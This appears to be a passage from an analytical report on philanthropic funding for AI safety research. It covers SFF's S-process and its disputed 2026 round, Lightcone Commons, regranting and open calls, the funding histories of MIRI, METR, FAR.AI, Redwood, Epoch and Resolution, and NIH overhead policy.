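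Averaging favours Y, which both evaluators like, while turn-taking favours Z, which only B likes. The two evaluators' values add up to 46 under averaging and 42 under turn-taking, but comparing these totals only makes sense if A and B use the same scale. If B multiplied every number by four, the turn-taking result would stay the same, because it depends only on how B ranks the options. Averaging would then give $2 million each to Y and Z and nothing to X, so an evaluator could gain influence by exaggerating.

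Turn-taking has a flaw too, because the order affects the result when the steps are large. If B went first, X would get $2 million and Z only $1 million. With very small steps, either order gives X $1.5 million, Y $1 million and Z $1.5 million.

The example broadly matches the fund's own account. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes an algorithm that distributes money from each evaluator in turn, using the evaluators' curves to set priorities. It adds that the process generally favours groups that at least one evaluator is excited about over groups that every evaluator is excited about. The recommendations that year included sums as small as $1,000, so the real steps must be much smaller than in the example. The evaluators' budgets are also unequal, because funders trust some evaluators more than others.

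The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also uses some averaging. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of everyone else's. SFF weights the average to give each real evaluator equal influence, which should address exaggeration. In 2026, the simulated evaluator accounted for $10.40 million of the $63.13 million recommended in the main round, or about a sixth.

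Because the curves cover more money than the funders provide, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can also work out what a larger budget would have paid for. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* explains that SFF simulated granting an extra $5 million after the 2025 round and published the results for other donors.

### The disputed 2026 round

Applications for SFF's 2026 main round closed on 22 April, and SFF published its recommendations on 30 September. It recommended 115 grants, totalling more than double the top of its $14–28 million estimate. The Freedom Track, one of two specialised tracks with their own evaluators, received $31.22 million against an estimate of $2–4 million. Applicants in April would therefore have had very little basis for planning a budget.

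One evaluator published a long complaint, *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), before the round had finished. SFF had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but according to the complaint, the required tasks took much longer. One task was to spend an hour skimming 150 to 200 applications and scoring each for interest, which allows 18 to 24 seconds for each. The evaluator probably read no application in full, and colleagues often relied on AI summaries.

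The curves also caused errors. One experienced evaluator's curves assigned no value to giving any group more than $1.7 million. The evaluator changed some of them after the critic objected. An evaluator from the round, possibly the same one, thought the curves made more sense in context but endorsed the rest of the criticism. The critic still guessed that SFF's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

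The fund's operator replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 applications, which left 36 minutes for each if they spent all 30 of their hours on them. Evaluators had received about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025. The operator also argued that a shorter application form would attract more low-effort submissions. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) drew on four rounds as an SFF evaluator and called the specific criticisms valid. He thought the process "was clearly breaking down" under the number of applications, but his overall view of SFF was still positive.

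There was a separate dispute over which applications SFF would support. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the process, tried new eligibility policies, partly to avoid funding many advocacy projects. It was still working on a final policy months after applications had closed. In September its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". SFC had also declined to facilitate some grants that evaluators had recommended, saying it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI.

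Turn-taking was a problem for SFC because it takes no account of harm. If evaluator A in the example thinks that Z's work is dangerous and values its first million at −20, B still gives Z $2 million, whereas averaging would give Z nothing. In 2023, an SFF evaluator could publicly disendorse a grant, but this only put an asterisk beside it in the published list. A check on harmful grants therefore seems reasonable. But SFC's check gave the operator something close to a veto in a process designed to leave decisions to evaluators and funders. Applicants also could not have known the final rules when they applied.

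SFC also invited nine organisations to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of good and harm was in dispute. It says this panel has no decision-making power, and that it was wrong to say in earlier messages that the panel could approve or veto grants. The four named members include the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, all of which received SFF money in 2023. Past grantees may give well-informed advice, but some could be commenting on their competitors.

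### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the S-process, also runs a streamlined version of it called Lightcone Commons. According to the launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), funders and evaluators each list projects in the order they would fund them. A funder can also include evaluators in the list, which lets those evaluators spend some of the funder's money.

When several people want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one funder would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the remaining $50,000. In the worked example with equal budgets, this rule gives X $1.5 million, Y $1 million and Z $1.5 million, the same amounts as taking turns in very small steps.

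Habryka removed much of what SFF's evaluators had complained about. Applicants don't need a speculation grant, the form has four required sections, and evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise. Staff read every application first and give it a star rating. One reader asked whether funding would end up following those ratings. It might, since nobody has time to read every application closely.

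No funder or evaluator can block another's grant. Habryka may refuse to process a payment through Lightcone's legal entities, but the funder can still send the money directly. Each funder decides for itself whether a grant would be harmful, which avoids a dispute like SFC's.

Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, so one who directs $5 million earns $100,000. The fee pays for a lot of careful work, but it also rewards evaluators for winning funders' trust. A funder who spends the suggested ten hours getting to know evaluators may find it hard to tell which ones are good at evaluating and which are only persuasive.

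The first round closed on 23 August, with recommendations due around 23 October. Lightcone had published no results by 1 November, but by mid-November Lightcone Commons had announced that the grants were decided. Habryka hopes to move to monthly rounds early in 2027.

### Regranting

Regranting means giving a budget to chosen individuals or organisations, who then award grants from it. At Manifund, a regrantor reads a public proposal, considers what they already know about the people involved, and decides alone, without needing a committee's agreement. Manifund seems to check projects before releasing money. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants made by 22 regrantors up to mid-2026, worth $5.1 million in total, an average of about $15,000 each.

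The regrantors' published reasons show how much they rely on personal knowledge. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gave $200,000 to Forethought, which studies how to navigate the arrival of superintelligent AI, after asking it to apply. Forethought raised $365,000 in the 2025 cycle, all of it from five regrantors. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new safety group in Sydney, and said colleagues had heavily influenced this judgement. Becker was Lyptus's only supporter on the platform.

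SFF's speculators are regrantors too. They approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026, while the evaluators were still working. Their awards can be larger than the evaluators would have chosen. In 2023, a training programme for alignment researchers received a speculation grant of $885,000. Evaluators for SFF and for Lightspeed Grants, a parallel process, later recommended a total of about $346,000 for the programme. SFF let the larger grant stand because reversing quick grants would defeat their purpose.

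### Open calls

In an open call, a funder invites anyone to apply and asks reviewers to choose which projects to fund. *We're building grantmaking.ai* explains why this suits small projects. Its organisers wanted to make grants of $5,000 to $50,000, which large institutions often can't evaluate cost-effectively. Anton Makiievskyi provided $1 million for the first round in 2026. The reviewers were Gavin Leech, co-founder of the research firm Arb; Ryan Kidd, who runs the training programme MATS; and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster. The priority deadline was 13 July and the reviewers aimed to decide by 28 July, according to Manifund (2026), which handled the payments.

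The round drew 581 applications. The organisers screened out 143, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received money, an average of $30,303 each. Three people sorted through hundreds of applications in about two weeks, but there was too little money for every endorsed project, and at least 58 got nothing. The organisers published the applications, reviews and decisions, which lets outsiders check the reasoning. They hoped to distribute about $1 million a month if the round went well, but by November they had not announced another round.

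A success rate of about 6% seems normal for calls like this. The blog Astral Codex Ten funded 42 of 654 applications to its 2025 programme, which was not limited to AI safety. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) acknowledges that some of the rejected ideas were good, but that the organisers couldn't study them in enough depth to feel comfortable supporting them.

The Long-Term Future Fund used to accept applications at any time and make 100 to 200 grants a year, but it made only 20 in 2025. When it closed, its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and policy-related work. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, also accepts applications at any time and concentrates on early-stage work. It has one full-time employee, Lowe Lundin, and two part-time advisers. It had published no grants by November, so it is too early to say whether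 it has replaced the old fund in practice. Several of the former managers still make grants part-time through Lightcone Commons and another small fund.

### Speed, error and connections

The waiting times below don't all start from the same point, and several are targets.

| Route | Time to a decision |
|---|---|
| Manifund regrants | Sometimes days |
| BlueDot Impact's rapid grants | 5 days on average |
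| Coefficient's grant for Tsimerman's institute | 12 days from first conversation |
| grantmaking.ai | 15 days from the deadline (planned) |
| Coefficient's grant to Resolution | 6 weeks from first conversation |
| Transformative AI Fund | 6–8 weeks (stated) |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | 2 months from the deadline (planned) |
| Coefficient's open calls | Within 3 months |
| SFF's 2026 main round | Just over 5 months from the deadline |

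SFF is slow because every applicant waits for the whole round to finish. The delay matters most to groups with little runway, the time they can operate on the money they have. A group with four months' runway when applications closed would have run out of money before SFF announced its 2026 grants, unless a speculator had helped.

Each method is prone to different mistakes. A regrantor can misjudge a friend's project with nobody to object, but the typical loss is small. An investigator at Coefficient has probably studied the group more closely than anyone else, but has to convince only one colleague, and a mistake could waste tens of millions of dollars. SFF's evaluators can correct one another, but they have little time and may draw curves that don't reflect what they think. Reviewers in an open call know less about most of their applicants than other funders do.

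Well-connected applicants have an advantage almost everywhere. By Manifund's count, the funders with a general application open to anyone expect to give about $142 million in 2026, under 8% of the total for all the funders it lists. The share that groups can apply for is somewhat higher, because Coefficient runs some open calls and one of its teams takes general applications in its area. For most of the money, though, a group has to get a funder's attention first.

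The judges overlap too. All three of grantmaking.ai's reviewers are also Manifund regrantors. Lightcone Commons' evaluators include Mowshowitz from SFF, Lundin from the Transformative AI Fund, and the two most prominent figures at MIRI. The funders may therefore be less independent of one another than they look, since impressing or annoying a few of these people can affect an applicant's chances with several funders. Using personal knowledge is reasonable, because a colleague may know things about a researcher that no application shows, but it is less useful for finding good people whom nobody in the network has met.

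Regranting gives a lone enthusiast the most freedom, followed by the S-process. Two regrantors who supported Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and Lightcone Commons, said they did so partly because it had difficulty getting money from the usual funders. This freedom can rescue good work that institutions avoid because it is odd or controversial. It can also lead to adverse selection, because the groups still looking for money include those that better-informed funders have already turned down, and the enthusiast may not know why. Regrantors can ask the other funders, but those funders may not want to share a damaging opinion of a group.

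### Too few grantmakers

Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its impact. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused grant teams. If those teams commit $1 billion in 2026, that would average about $23 million per person. Coefficient said in September that it was "hiring aggressively", but its careers page listed no open roles in mid-October, so the staff shortage may partly reflect a lack of suitable candidates or of managers to train them.

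The shortage looks puzzling given SFF's experience. Its twelve part-time evaluators recommended $63 million in grants in 2026. If each worked the official 30 hours, they recommended about $175,000 per hour of work, and nearly $60,000 per hour even if they worked three times as long. If this process produces good grants, Coefficient could hire a few dozen knowledgeable people for a month and clear much of its backlog.

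SFF's evaluators spend less time per dollar than Coefficient's staff partly because their jobs differ. SFF's evaluators respond to applications, often from groups they already know. Coefficient's staff also decide which organisations ought to exist, look for founders and help them to start, which takes far longer per dollar. But judging by their own complaints, SFF's evaluators also seem to save some time by doing the job less well than they would like.

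The shortage also affects which groups get money. Awarding one $20 million grant takes an investigator much less time than awarding a thousand small grants that add up to the same amount. Coefficient has increasingly left small awards to others. In September 2026 it handed its programme for people moving into AI safety careers to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it.

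## What individual groups live on

Research groups rely on Coefficient Giving's large awards to very different degrees. Resolution has no other funder yet, while METR doesn't name Coefficient among its funders. Public records allow a comparison of these two with MIRI, FAR.AI, Redwood Research and Epoch AI.

The same award can look much larger in one funding record than in another, and a third may omit it. A group's announcement usually includes all the money funders have promised, regardless of how many years it covers. A tax return covers one year but may include the full amount of a multi-year pledge. Grant databases often list only the intermediary that sent the payment.

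### MIRI before 2021

MIRI has by far the longest record. Its tax returns for 2010 to 2024 show total revenue of $65.5 million, including $914,898 in 2010, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. In 2011 MIRI earned 30% of its revenue from selling services, but that income fell to $1,203 in 2013 and has never been more than about $30,000 a year since.

For the next few years MIRI relied heavily on small donors. Soares (2015), then its executive director, announced that its summer 2015 appeal had raised $631,957 from 263 donors. They gave about $2,400 each on average, and the appeal supplied 40% of the year's contributions.

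Open Philanthropy began funding MIRI in 2016, despite reservations about its research. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)* estimates that the foundation gave about $14.8 million from 2016 to 2020. That equals 57% of the $25.8 million in contributions on MIRI's returns for those years, but the real share must be lower because some of Open Philanthropy's 2020 award must have gone into a later year's accounts. The award was $7.7 million over two years, and MIRI's contributions from all donors in 2020 were only $7.6 million. If half of the award went into later accounts, the share was 42%. Although MIRI is the group best known for its individual donors, it relied on one foundation for a large part of its income during those five years.

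### A windfall that lasted four years

In 2021 MIRI received $25.8 million in contributions, almost exactly as much as in the previous five years combined. Much of this probably came from cryptocurrency wealth. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) mentions substantial support from crypto-linked donors in past boom years, and 2021 was a boom year.

Vitalik Buterin, the best known of these donors, has given MIRI $5.4 million in total, which is too little to account for most of the money. Even if he gave all of it in 2021, and MIRI also recorded all of Open Philanthropy's 2020 award in 2021, about $12.7 million came from other donors. The public version of the return omits their names. MIRI also lost $495,133 selling assets in 2021. The loss could have come from selling donated cryptocurrency after its price fell, or from selling shares.

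MIRI used this money to cover most of its costs for the next few years. From 2022 to 2024 it spent $18.7 million and received $3.4 million in contributions, equal to 18% of its spending. In 2024 its contributions were $595,907, less than its investment income.

MIRI had hardly been asking for donations, so its 2024 tax return is not strong evidence that donors had given up on it. It had planned a formal fundraiser for that year, its first since 2019, but MIRI (2024) reported that it still had just over two years of reserves. This is consistent with the tax return, which shows net assets of $15.2 million at the end of 2024, enough for about two years and four months at that year's rate of spending.

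### MIRI's return to public fundraising

In late 2025, MIRI expected to finish the year with $10 million. It wanted $16 million, or two years of its projected budget, so it set out to raise the other $6 million by 31 December (MIRI, 2025). SFF had promised to match other donors' gifts dollar for dollar, up to $1.6 million.

Before Christmas Day donors had given MIRI $514,853, so under this condition more than $1 million of SFF's grant was still at risk. They gave another $1.29 million in the last week of the year, including $582,427 on New Year's Eve. MIRI's first count came to just over $1.6 million, barely enough to secure the full match. Late cheques, employers' matching gifts and other payments later raised the total to $1.8 million.

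About 350 donors gave to MIRI's appeal. The 155 who had given before provided 62% of the money, and 195 new donors provided the rest. With SFF's match, the appeal raised $3.4 million, more than any earlier MIRI fundraiser but only 57% of the target. MIRI suggests that a fall in cryptocurrency prices at the end of 2025 may have reduced donations.

Two people then gave far more than everyone else combined. An anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January 2026 to complete the $6 million, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. The appeal, the match and these two gifts raised $16.3 million for MIRI in a few months. Moskovitz gave 61% of that total, and the 350 donors gave 11%. The Herfindahl index, which measures concentration, is about 0.42 for this money, equivalent to about 2.4 donors giving equal amounts.

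Moskovitz gave to MIRI personally rather than through Coefficient Giving, but both MIRI and Resolution now depend heavily on his fortune.

Since about 2022 MIRI has mainly tried to warn the public and policymakers about superintelligence, and it does only a small amount of technical alignment work, so the response to its 2025 appeal shouldn't be read as donors' judgment of its technical research. Its projected 2026 budget had $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, mostly on governance. Before the appeal, MIRI said it didn't know how many of its past funders would support the new work.

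### METR's many funders

METR's first large funding came from a group of philanthropists through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. The initiative raised about $38 million for a joint project by METR and the research institute RAND. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million. The initiative's members include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, who give mostly to causes such as health and poverty. The notice doesn't list which members paid for METR's work.

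The $17 million exceeds METR's 2024 revenue of $13.6 million, so at least $3.4 million of it must belong to other years. The amount from other years is probably much larger, because METR had other funders in 2024. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a page compiled from tax data, lists grants that year from Founders Pledge, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit METR split off from. The largest grant was over $4.5 million, about a third of the contributions METR received.

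The largest funder's share is at least a third. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation runs donor-advised funds, so its name on a grant doesn't show who supplied the money, and one donor can give through several such organisations.

METR spent $8.2 million in 2024 and ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million, according to ProPublica. That would have lasted about eight months at the same rate of spending, a much smaller reserve than MIRI's. The $5.4 million equals the year's surplus, so METR started the year with no net assets on its own books.

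The list of funders on METR's website is now much longer. It doesn't include Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others", so the omission doesn't prove that Coefficient has never funded METR. Some of Moskovitz's money may still reach METR through SFF.

METR also asks the public for donations. METR's *Why donate?* recommends giving through every.org, a donation website that passes the money on in batches for METR to use as it likes. METR cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, though in an earlier appeal it was open to such gifts if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

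The tighter rule is likely to cost METR more from 2027, when many Anthropic employees will be able to sell or give away their shares. METR competes with AI companies for staff, and it said in the earlier appeal that fundraising limited how many people it could hire.

### How many funders FAR.AI has

FAR.AI studies how AI systems can be made to fail or deceive, and runs workshops and a shared office in Berkeley. It secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The announcement lists five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. FAR.AI planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 and to start a technical governance team. It says that having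 a range of funders makes it more resilient.

FAR.AI hasn't published how much each of its funders gave. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, which draws on funders' tax filings, lists four grants for 2025, totaling $15.4 million. The National Philanthropic Trust paid $14.4 million of that, or 94%. The trust runs donor-advised funds, so the money could have come from one donor or several. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, paid another 4%. If the trust's payment also came from their money, the couple supplied 98% of these grants. If it came from several unrelated donors, FAR.AI's funding is as well diversified as it suggests.

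The four grants add up to only about half of the $30 million. Funders may be paying some of their commitments over several years, and the database can miss payers that don't file the relevant returns. Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Fund and the Georgetown centre don't appear among the four. The AI Safety Fund's contribution is probably small, since its grants to the groups it chose alongside FAR.AI averaged about half a million dollars.

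FAR.AI has grown quickly. Grantable's records show $1.4 million in grants for 2022, the year it was founded, and Kindora's *FAR AI INC* lists revenue of $8.1 million and spending of $2.8 million for 2023. Databases like these need some caution, however. Kindora puts the total of all recorded foundation grants at $5.4 million, but lists $14.6 million from the National Philanthropic Trust alone.

FAR.AI also does paid consulting, at market rates where practical. It caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its yearly total, as it explains in *We are committed to transparency*. On revenue of $15.4 million, the cap would be about $1.5 million. The cap also covers charities acting on a developer's behalf. It isn't clear whether that includes the AI Safety Fund, because both AI companies and independent philanthropists paid into it.

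### Redwood's empty year

Redwood Research reported revenue of $22,060 for 2024, of which contributions made up $9,659. It spent $2.9 million that year, drawing on contributions from earlier years. According to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, Redwood received $35.3 million in contributions from 2021 to 2023 and still had net assets of $6.5 million at the end of 2024. At its 2024 rate of spending, it could have gone about two more years without a grant.

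Redwood's contributions came to $13,900,000 in 2021, then $11,974,000 and $9,398,000 in the next two years. All three totals are whole thousands, which would be very unlikely if the money came from hundreds of small gifts, so Redwood probably relied on a few institutional grants. Open Philanthropy recorded four early general support grants to Redwood, totaling $9.42 million. If Redwood recorded all four in 2021, they made up 68% of that year's contributions.

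Redwood's spending fell from $12.6 million in 2023 to $2.9 million in 2024. Its research probably shrank by less, because Redwood had also been running Constellation, a shared office for AI safety researchers. Redwood's 2022 return lists a head of operations for Constellation. Still, four of the technical staff on the 2023 return left during that year, so the research team shrank too.

The new two-year grant from Coefficient Giving is worth at least $35 million a year, about twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024. Each year should bring in roughly as much as the total contributions Redwood received from 2021 through 2023.

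Press reports have used a lower figure. The headline of Stan's article describes Redwood as running on a $36 million grant. This is close to half of Coefficient's total, so the two figures don't have to conflict. The $36 million is probably one year's funding or the first of two payments, though it could also be a separate grant.

### Epoch AI's list and its tax return

Epoch AI publishes the date and amount of nearly every gift of $70,000 or more, so its dependence on Coefficient is easy to calculate. The table groups these gifts by year, in millions of dollars.

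| Year | Coefficient Giving | Other listed donors | Coefficient's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 1.96 | 0 | 100% |
| 2023 | 7.11 | 0.10 | 99% |
| 2024 | 4.13 | 0.08 | 98% |
| 2025 | 8.57 | 1.39 | 86% |
| 2026 | 26.07 | 0.65 | 98% |

Epoch diversified its funding in 2025. Four individuals gave a total of $1.3 million, and the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio gave $85,000. Schmidt Sciences gave an undisclosed amount, so Coefficient's true share was a little below 86%. In 2026, a large new grant from Coefficient brought its share back up to 98%. The only other listed donor that year was SFF, which gave $195,000 in May, probably as one of its quick speculation grants, and $451,000 after its main round.

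The 2026 total seems to include only the first year of Epoch's $68 million renewal, so adding the two figures would count that year twice. Coefficient describes the renewal as more than double its support over the previous four years, which is consistent with the $21.8 million in Coefficient grants that Epoch lists for 2022 to 2025.

These shares leave out Epoch's contract income, because Epoch names its clients but not what they pay. The contracts would have to be worth about $25 million to bring Coefficient's share of the 2026 total down to half. That seems very unlikely for a group whose list includes engagements as small as $30,000. Epoch also invests part of its funds, so it may have investment income.

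Epoch's own tax return does not yet show most of its funding. Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc* reproduces the first one, for 2024, which reports revenue of just $180,010. Of that, $100,000 came from selling services, and the other $80,010 is almost exactly the $80,000 that Sentinel Bio gave in September 2024. Coefficient's $4.1 million for that year is missing, probably because another organisation was still receiving most of Epoch's money on its behalf, as a fiscal sponsor does.

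The return also shows that Epoch used cash accounting, meaning it recorded money when it arrived. If Epoch still does this, the three-year renewal will appear on its returns a year at a time instead of all in 2026.

### Resolution's single award

Resolution is too new to have an income history and has only one award, from Coefficient. The guaranteed part alone, $108 million, is more than MIRI's total revenue from 2010 to 2024.

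Resolution hasn't announced how many years the money is meant to cover, so its annual funding can't be compared directly with that of the other groups. The base would come to $36 million a year over three years, about the same as Redwood's new grant, or $21.6 million a year over five, slightly less than Epoch's. It includes a small regranting budget for alignment research elsewhere and for infrastructure that the field shares, so some groups may soon receive Coefficient's money through Resolution.

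### The six groups compared

| Group | Latest income figures | Largest payer's share | Type of money | How it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1.5 million (2024); $16.3 million raised from December 2025 to early 2026 | Moskovitz, 61% of the $16.3 million | Mostly donations, plus a matching grant | Small donors, then foundation grants, a windfall in 2021 and a public appeal in 2025 |
| METR | $13.6 million (2024) | At least a third, payer not public | Grants and donations, with a small contract | First large funding in 2024, now more than a dozen named funders |
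| FAR.AI | $8.1 million (2023); over $30 million committed in 2025 | 94% of traceable 2025 grants came through one intermediary | Mostly grants, with some consulting | Rapid growth since 2022 |
| Redwood Research | $22,060 (2024); about $35 million a year from the new grant | Coefficient, probably nearly all of the new money | Grants | Large grants in 2021–2023, almost nothing in 2024, then its largest grant |
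| Epoch AI | $26.7 million in listed gifts (2026) | Coefficient, 98% | Mostly grants, with some contracts | Some diversification in 2025, reversed in 2026 |
| Resolution | $108 million base and $52 million conditional, period not announced | Coefficient, 100% | One grant | New |

The main difference among the six groups is that MIRI and METR get a good deal of their income from individuals, while the other four rely almost entirely on institutional grants. None of the six is known to get a large share of its income from contracts.

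Age may be part of the reason. MIRI had sixteen years to find supporters before Open Philanthropy's first grant, and returning donors gave most of the money individuals contributed to its 2025 appeal. A group as new as Resolution has no past donors to ask. But age doesn't explain everything, because METR has many more funders than Redwood even though its separate accounts begin three years later.

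A high public profile probably also helps groups attract individual donors. MIRI launched its appeal a few months after its two best-known researchers published a bestselling book. METR is widely known for finding that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. Epoch fits this pattern less well. It also publishes for a wide audience and asks for donations, but its list for 2026 includes no individual donors.

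METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees. This may reassure other donors, and METR cites its independence as a reason to give, but the policy rules out some of the people most likely to be interested in its work. FAR.AI also limits its income from AI companies, and it still relies on institutions for funding.

Groups supported by grants seem to be the ones with expensive plans. Redwood, Epoch and Resolution are all expanding fast, and small donors couldn't pay for that growth. MIRI's most successful fundraiser brought in $1.8 million from 350 people, and Resolution would need sixty fundraisers like it to match its base grant.

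Six hand-picked cases can't show that any of these features causes a group to be funded in a particular way. Funding probably also shapes some of the features. MIRI's book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned, and MIRI was funded largely by past donations at the time, so donations helped pay for the public profile that now attracts donors. The comparison also leaves out every group that was equally old, well known or ambitious but didn't raise enough money to survive.

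## What dependence on grants does to a research group

A grant usually funds a research group for a year or two, after which the group has to raise money again. At the end of 2024, METR had enough money to operate for about eight months, and MIRI had enough for more than two years.

### Runway, renewals and hiring

To work out its runway, a group divides the money it can spend freely by its monthly costs. With $1.2 million in the bank and costs of $100,000 a month, it has 12 months. If it needs two months to give staff notice and close down properly, and its funder takes five months to decide, as SFF did in 2026, it has to apply for more money by month five. If it hires three people and its costs rise to $150,000 a month, its runway shrinks to eight months and it has to apply by month one.

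Groups often have to hire before they know what they will receive. If a group applies for two grants of $500,000 and thinks it has a 60% chance of each, its expected income is $600,000, but it will actually get $1 million, $500,000 or nothing. If the two funders decide independently, the chance of getting nothing is 16%. If they rely on the same advisers, it could be as high as 40%. AI safety funders share many evaluators, so a director should probably plan on a figure between the two. Short contracts reduce the risk for the group, but a researcher with an offer from an AI company has little reason to accept one.

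Applying also takes staff time. grantmaking.ai's first round drew 581 applications for $1 million. If each took ten hours, and an applicant's hour was worth $50, the applicants together spent about $290,000 worth of time. Small grants take the most time per dollar. Epoch's $68 million renewal was over two thousand times larger than a $30,000 grant, and applying for it surely took more work, but not two thousand times more. Rejected applicants may not learn much from applying. Foresight Institute, whose grants are typically $30,000 to $100,000, takes about three months to review proposals and gives no individual feedback to applicants it rejects.

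### A budget that can't pay the rent

A group can have enough income for the year and still be unable to pay its rent. The group in this table has two research projects, each with its own restricted grant. The figures are in thousands of dollars.

| Purpose | Yearly cost | Money received for it | Available for overhead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Project A: salaries and computing | 900 | 1,100 | 90 |
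| Project B: salaries and computing | 700 | 900 | 70 |
| Rent | 180 | 0 | – |
| Management, accounting and insurance | 220 | 0 | – |
| General support | – | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,100 | 260 |

The group's income exceeds its costs by $100,000, but each project's funder limits overhead spending to 10% of that project's direct costs, which comes to $160,000 in total. General support raises this to $260,000, but overhead costs $400,000. After paying for management, accounting and insurance, the group has $40,000 left for rent, enough to last until late March, while $240,000 of project money is unspent.

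Spending project B's surplus on another researcher would free only about $12,000 for overhead, and the new researcher would also need office space. The group could ask its funders to release the surplus, or to let it charge each project for the office space it uses. The group's real overhead is 25% of its direct costs, and if both funders paid that rate, the same $2.1 million would cover all its costs.

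Groups like Epoch and Redwood mostly avoid this problem because Coefficient Giving supports them generously and with few restrictions. A group that depends on several small project grants is much more exposed to it.

### Biomedical institutes and negotiated overhead

Independent biomedical institutes face a similar problem, but their main funder pays overhead under a formal system. The Association of Independent Research Institutes represents more than 80 American nonprofits (AIRI, 2023). Most get the bulk of their money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, and many have no income from tuition or patients. The president of one member, Brenner of Sanford Burnham Prebys in San Diego, wrote in *The Unacceptable Cost of Capping Indirect Costs* that the institute expected more than $72 million from NIH in 2025.

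The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Indirect Costs Policy for Research Grants* (2026) explains how indirect cost rates are set and applied. An institution documents what it spends on facilities and administration, then negotiates a percentage with the government. The rate normally lasts two to four years, and federal agencies generally apply it to every grant the institution wins. They apply it to only part of a project's direct costs, excluding equipment, rent charged to the project, tuition and most of any large subcontract.

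An institution therefore receives less overhead than its official rate suggests. NBER's *Indirect Cost Recovery in Research Funding*, which summarises a study of 354 institutions, puts the average negotiated rate at 58% and average overhead payments at 42% of direct costs. If $276,000 of a project's $1 million in direct costs is exempt, a 58% rate applies to the other $724,000 and brings in about $420,000.

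Private foundations pay much less for overhead, often 15% or under. Part of the gap is bookkeeping, because foundations may count some items as direct costs that the government counts as overhead. Still, Sanford Burnham Prebys' *Building a Stronger Foundation for Science* (2025) acknowledges that foundation grants don't cover the full cost of the research. Institutes can make up the difference from other money only because foundations supply a small share of US biomedical research funding, about 6%.

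Most independent AI safety groups get nearly all their income from foundations and wealthy donors. They have no government overhead rate to rely on, so they need general support to cover the costs that NIH overhead covers at a biomedical institute.

### The attempt to cap NIH overhead at 15%

On the night of Friday 7 February 2025, NIH announced that it would pay all institutions a flat 15% for overhead from the following Monday. In the example above, overhead would have fallen from $420,000 to about $109,000, and the whole award by 22%. A study cited by the Congressional Research Service estimated that most universities would lose 15–20% of their yearly NIH funding. Independent institutes would probably have suffered more, because they often have higher overhead rates and little other income.

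Three groups of plaintiffs sued on the Monday. A federal court permanently barred the cap in April 2025, an appeals court upheld that ruling in January 2026, and negotiated rates never changed. The judges found that the cap broke NIH's own rules and a provision that Congress has included in spending laws since 2018. FABBS's *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026) reported that the administration let the deadline for going to the Supreme Court pass and dropped its appeals over similar caps at three other agencies.

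The administration is still trying to spend less on overhead. Its 2027 budget again proposed capping it at 15% and removing the provision that protects negotiated rates. Zhang (2026), in *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs*, described a separate proposed rule for federal grants that would leave negotiated rates alone but have agencies prefer institutions with lower ones, "all else being equal." That preference would put many independent institutes at a disadvantage. The rule would also stop institutions from charging for journal subscriptions and some other costs without prior approval.

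A temporary block on this rule expires on 11 December 2026 with the government's current stopgap funding, according to Research!America's *Finalize FY27 Appropriations and Block the OMB Proposed Rule*. The Senate's draft spending bills would preserve the rates negotiated for 2024 but not block the rule, as Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* explained in November. As of early December, the 15% cap has failed in court and the old rates apply, but Congress hasn't decided what happens next.

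A good overhead rate also does little for an institute that can't win grants. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) found that NIH made significantly fewer awards in 2025 and fewer again in 2026, and took longer to make them. From May to July 2025, its cumulative funding for outside research was about 20% below the previous year's. A government shutdown that autumn caused further delays. Public funders cover overhead more predictably than philanthropies do, but lately their grants haven't been a very safe source of income.

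### The public support test

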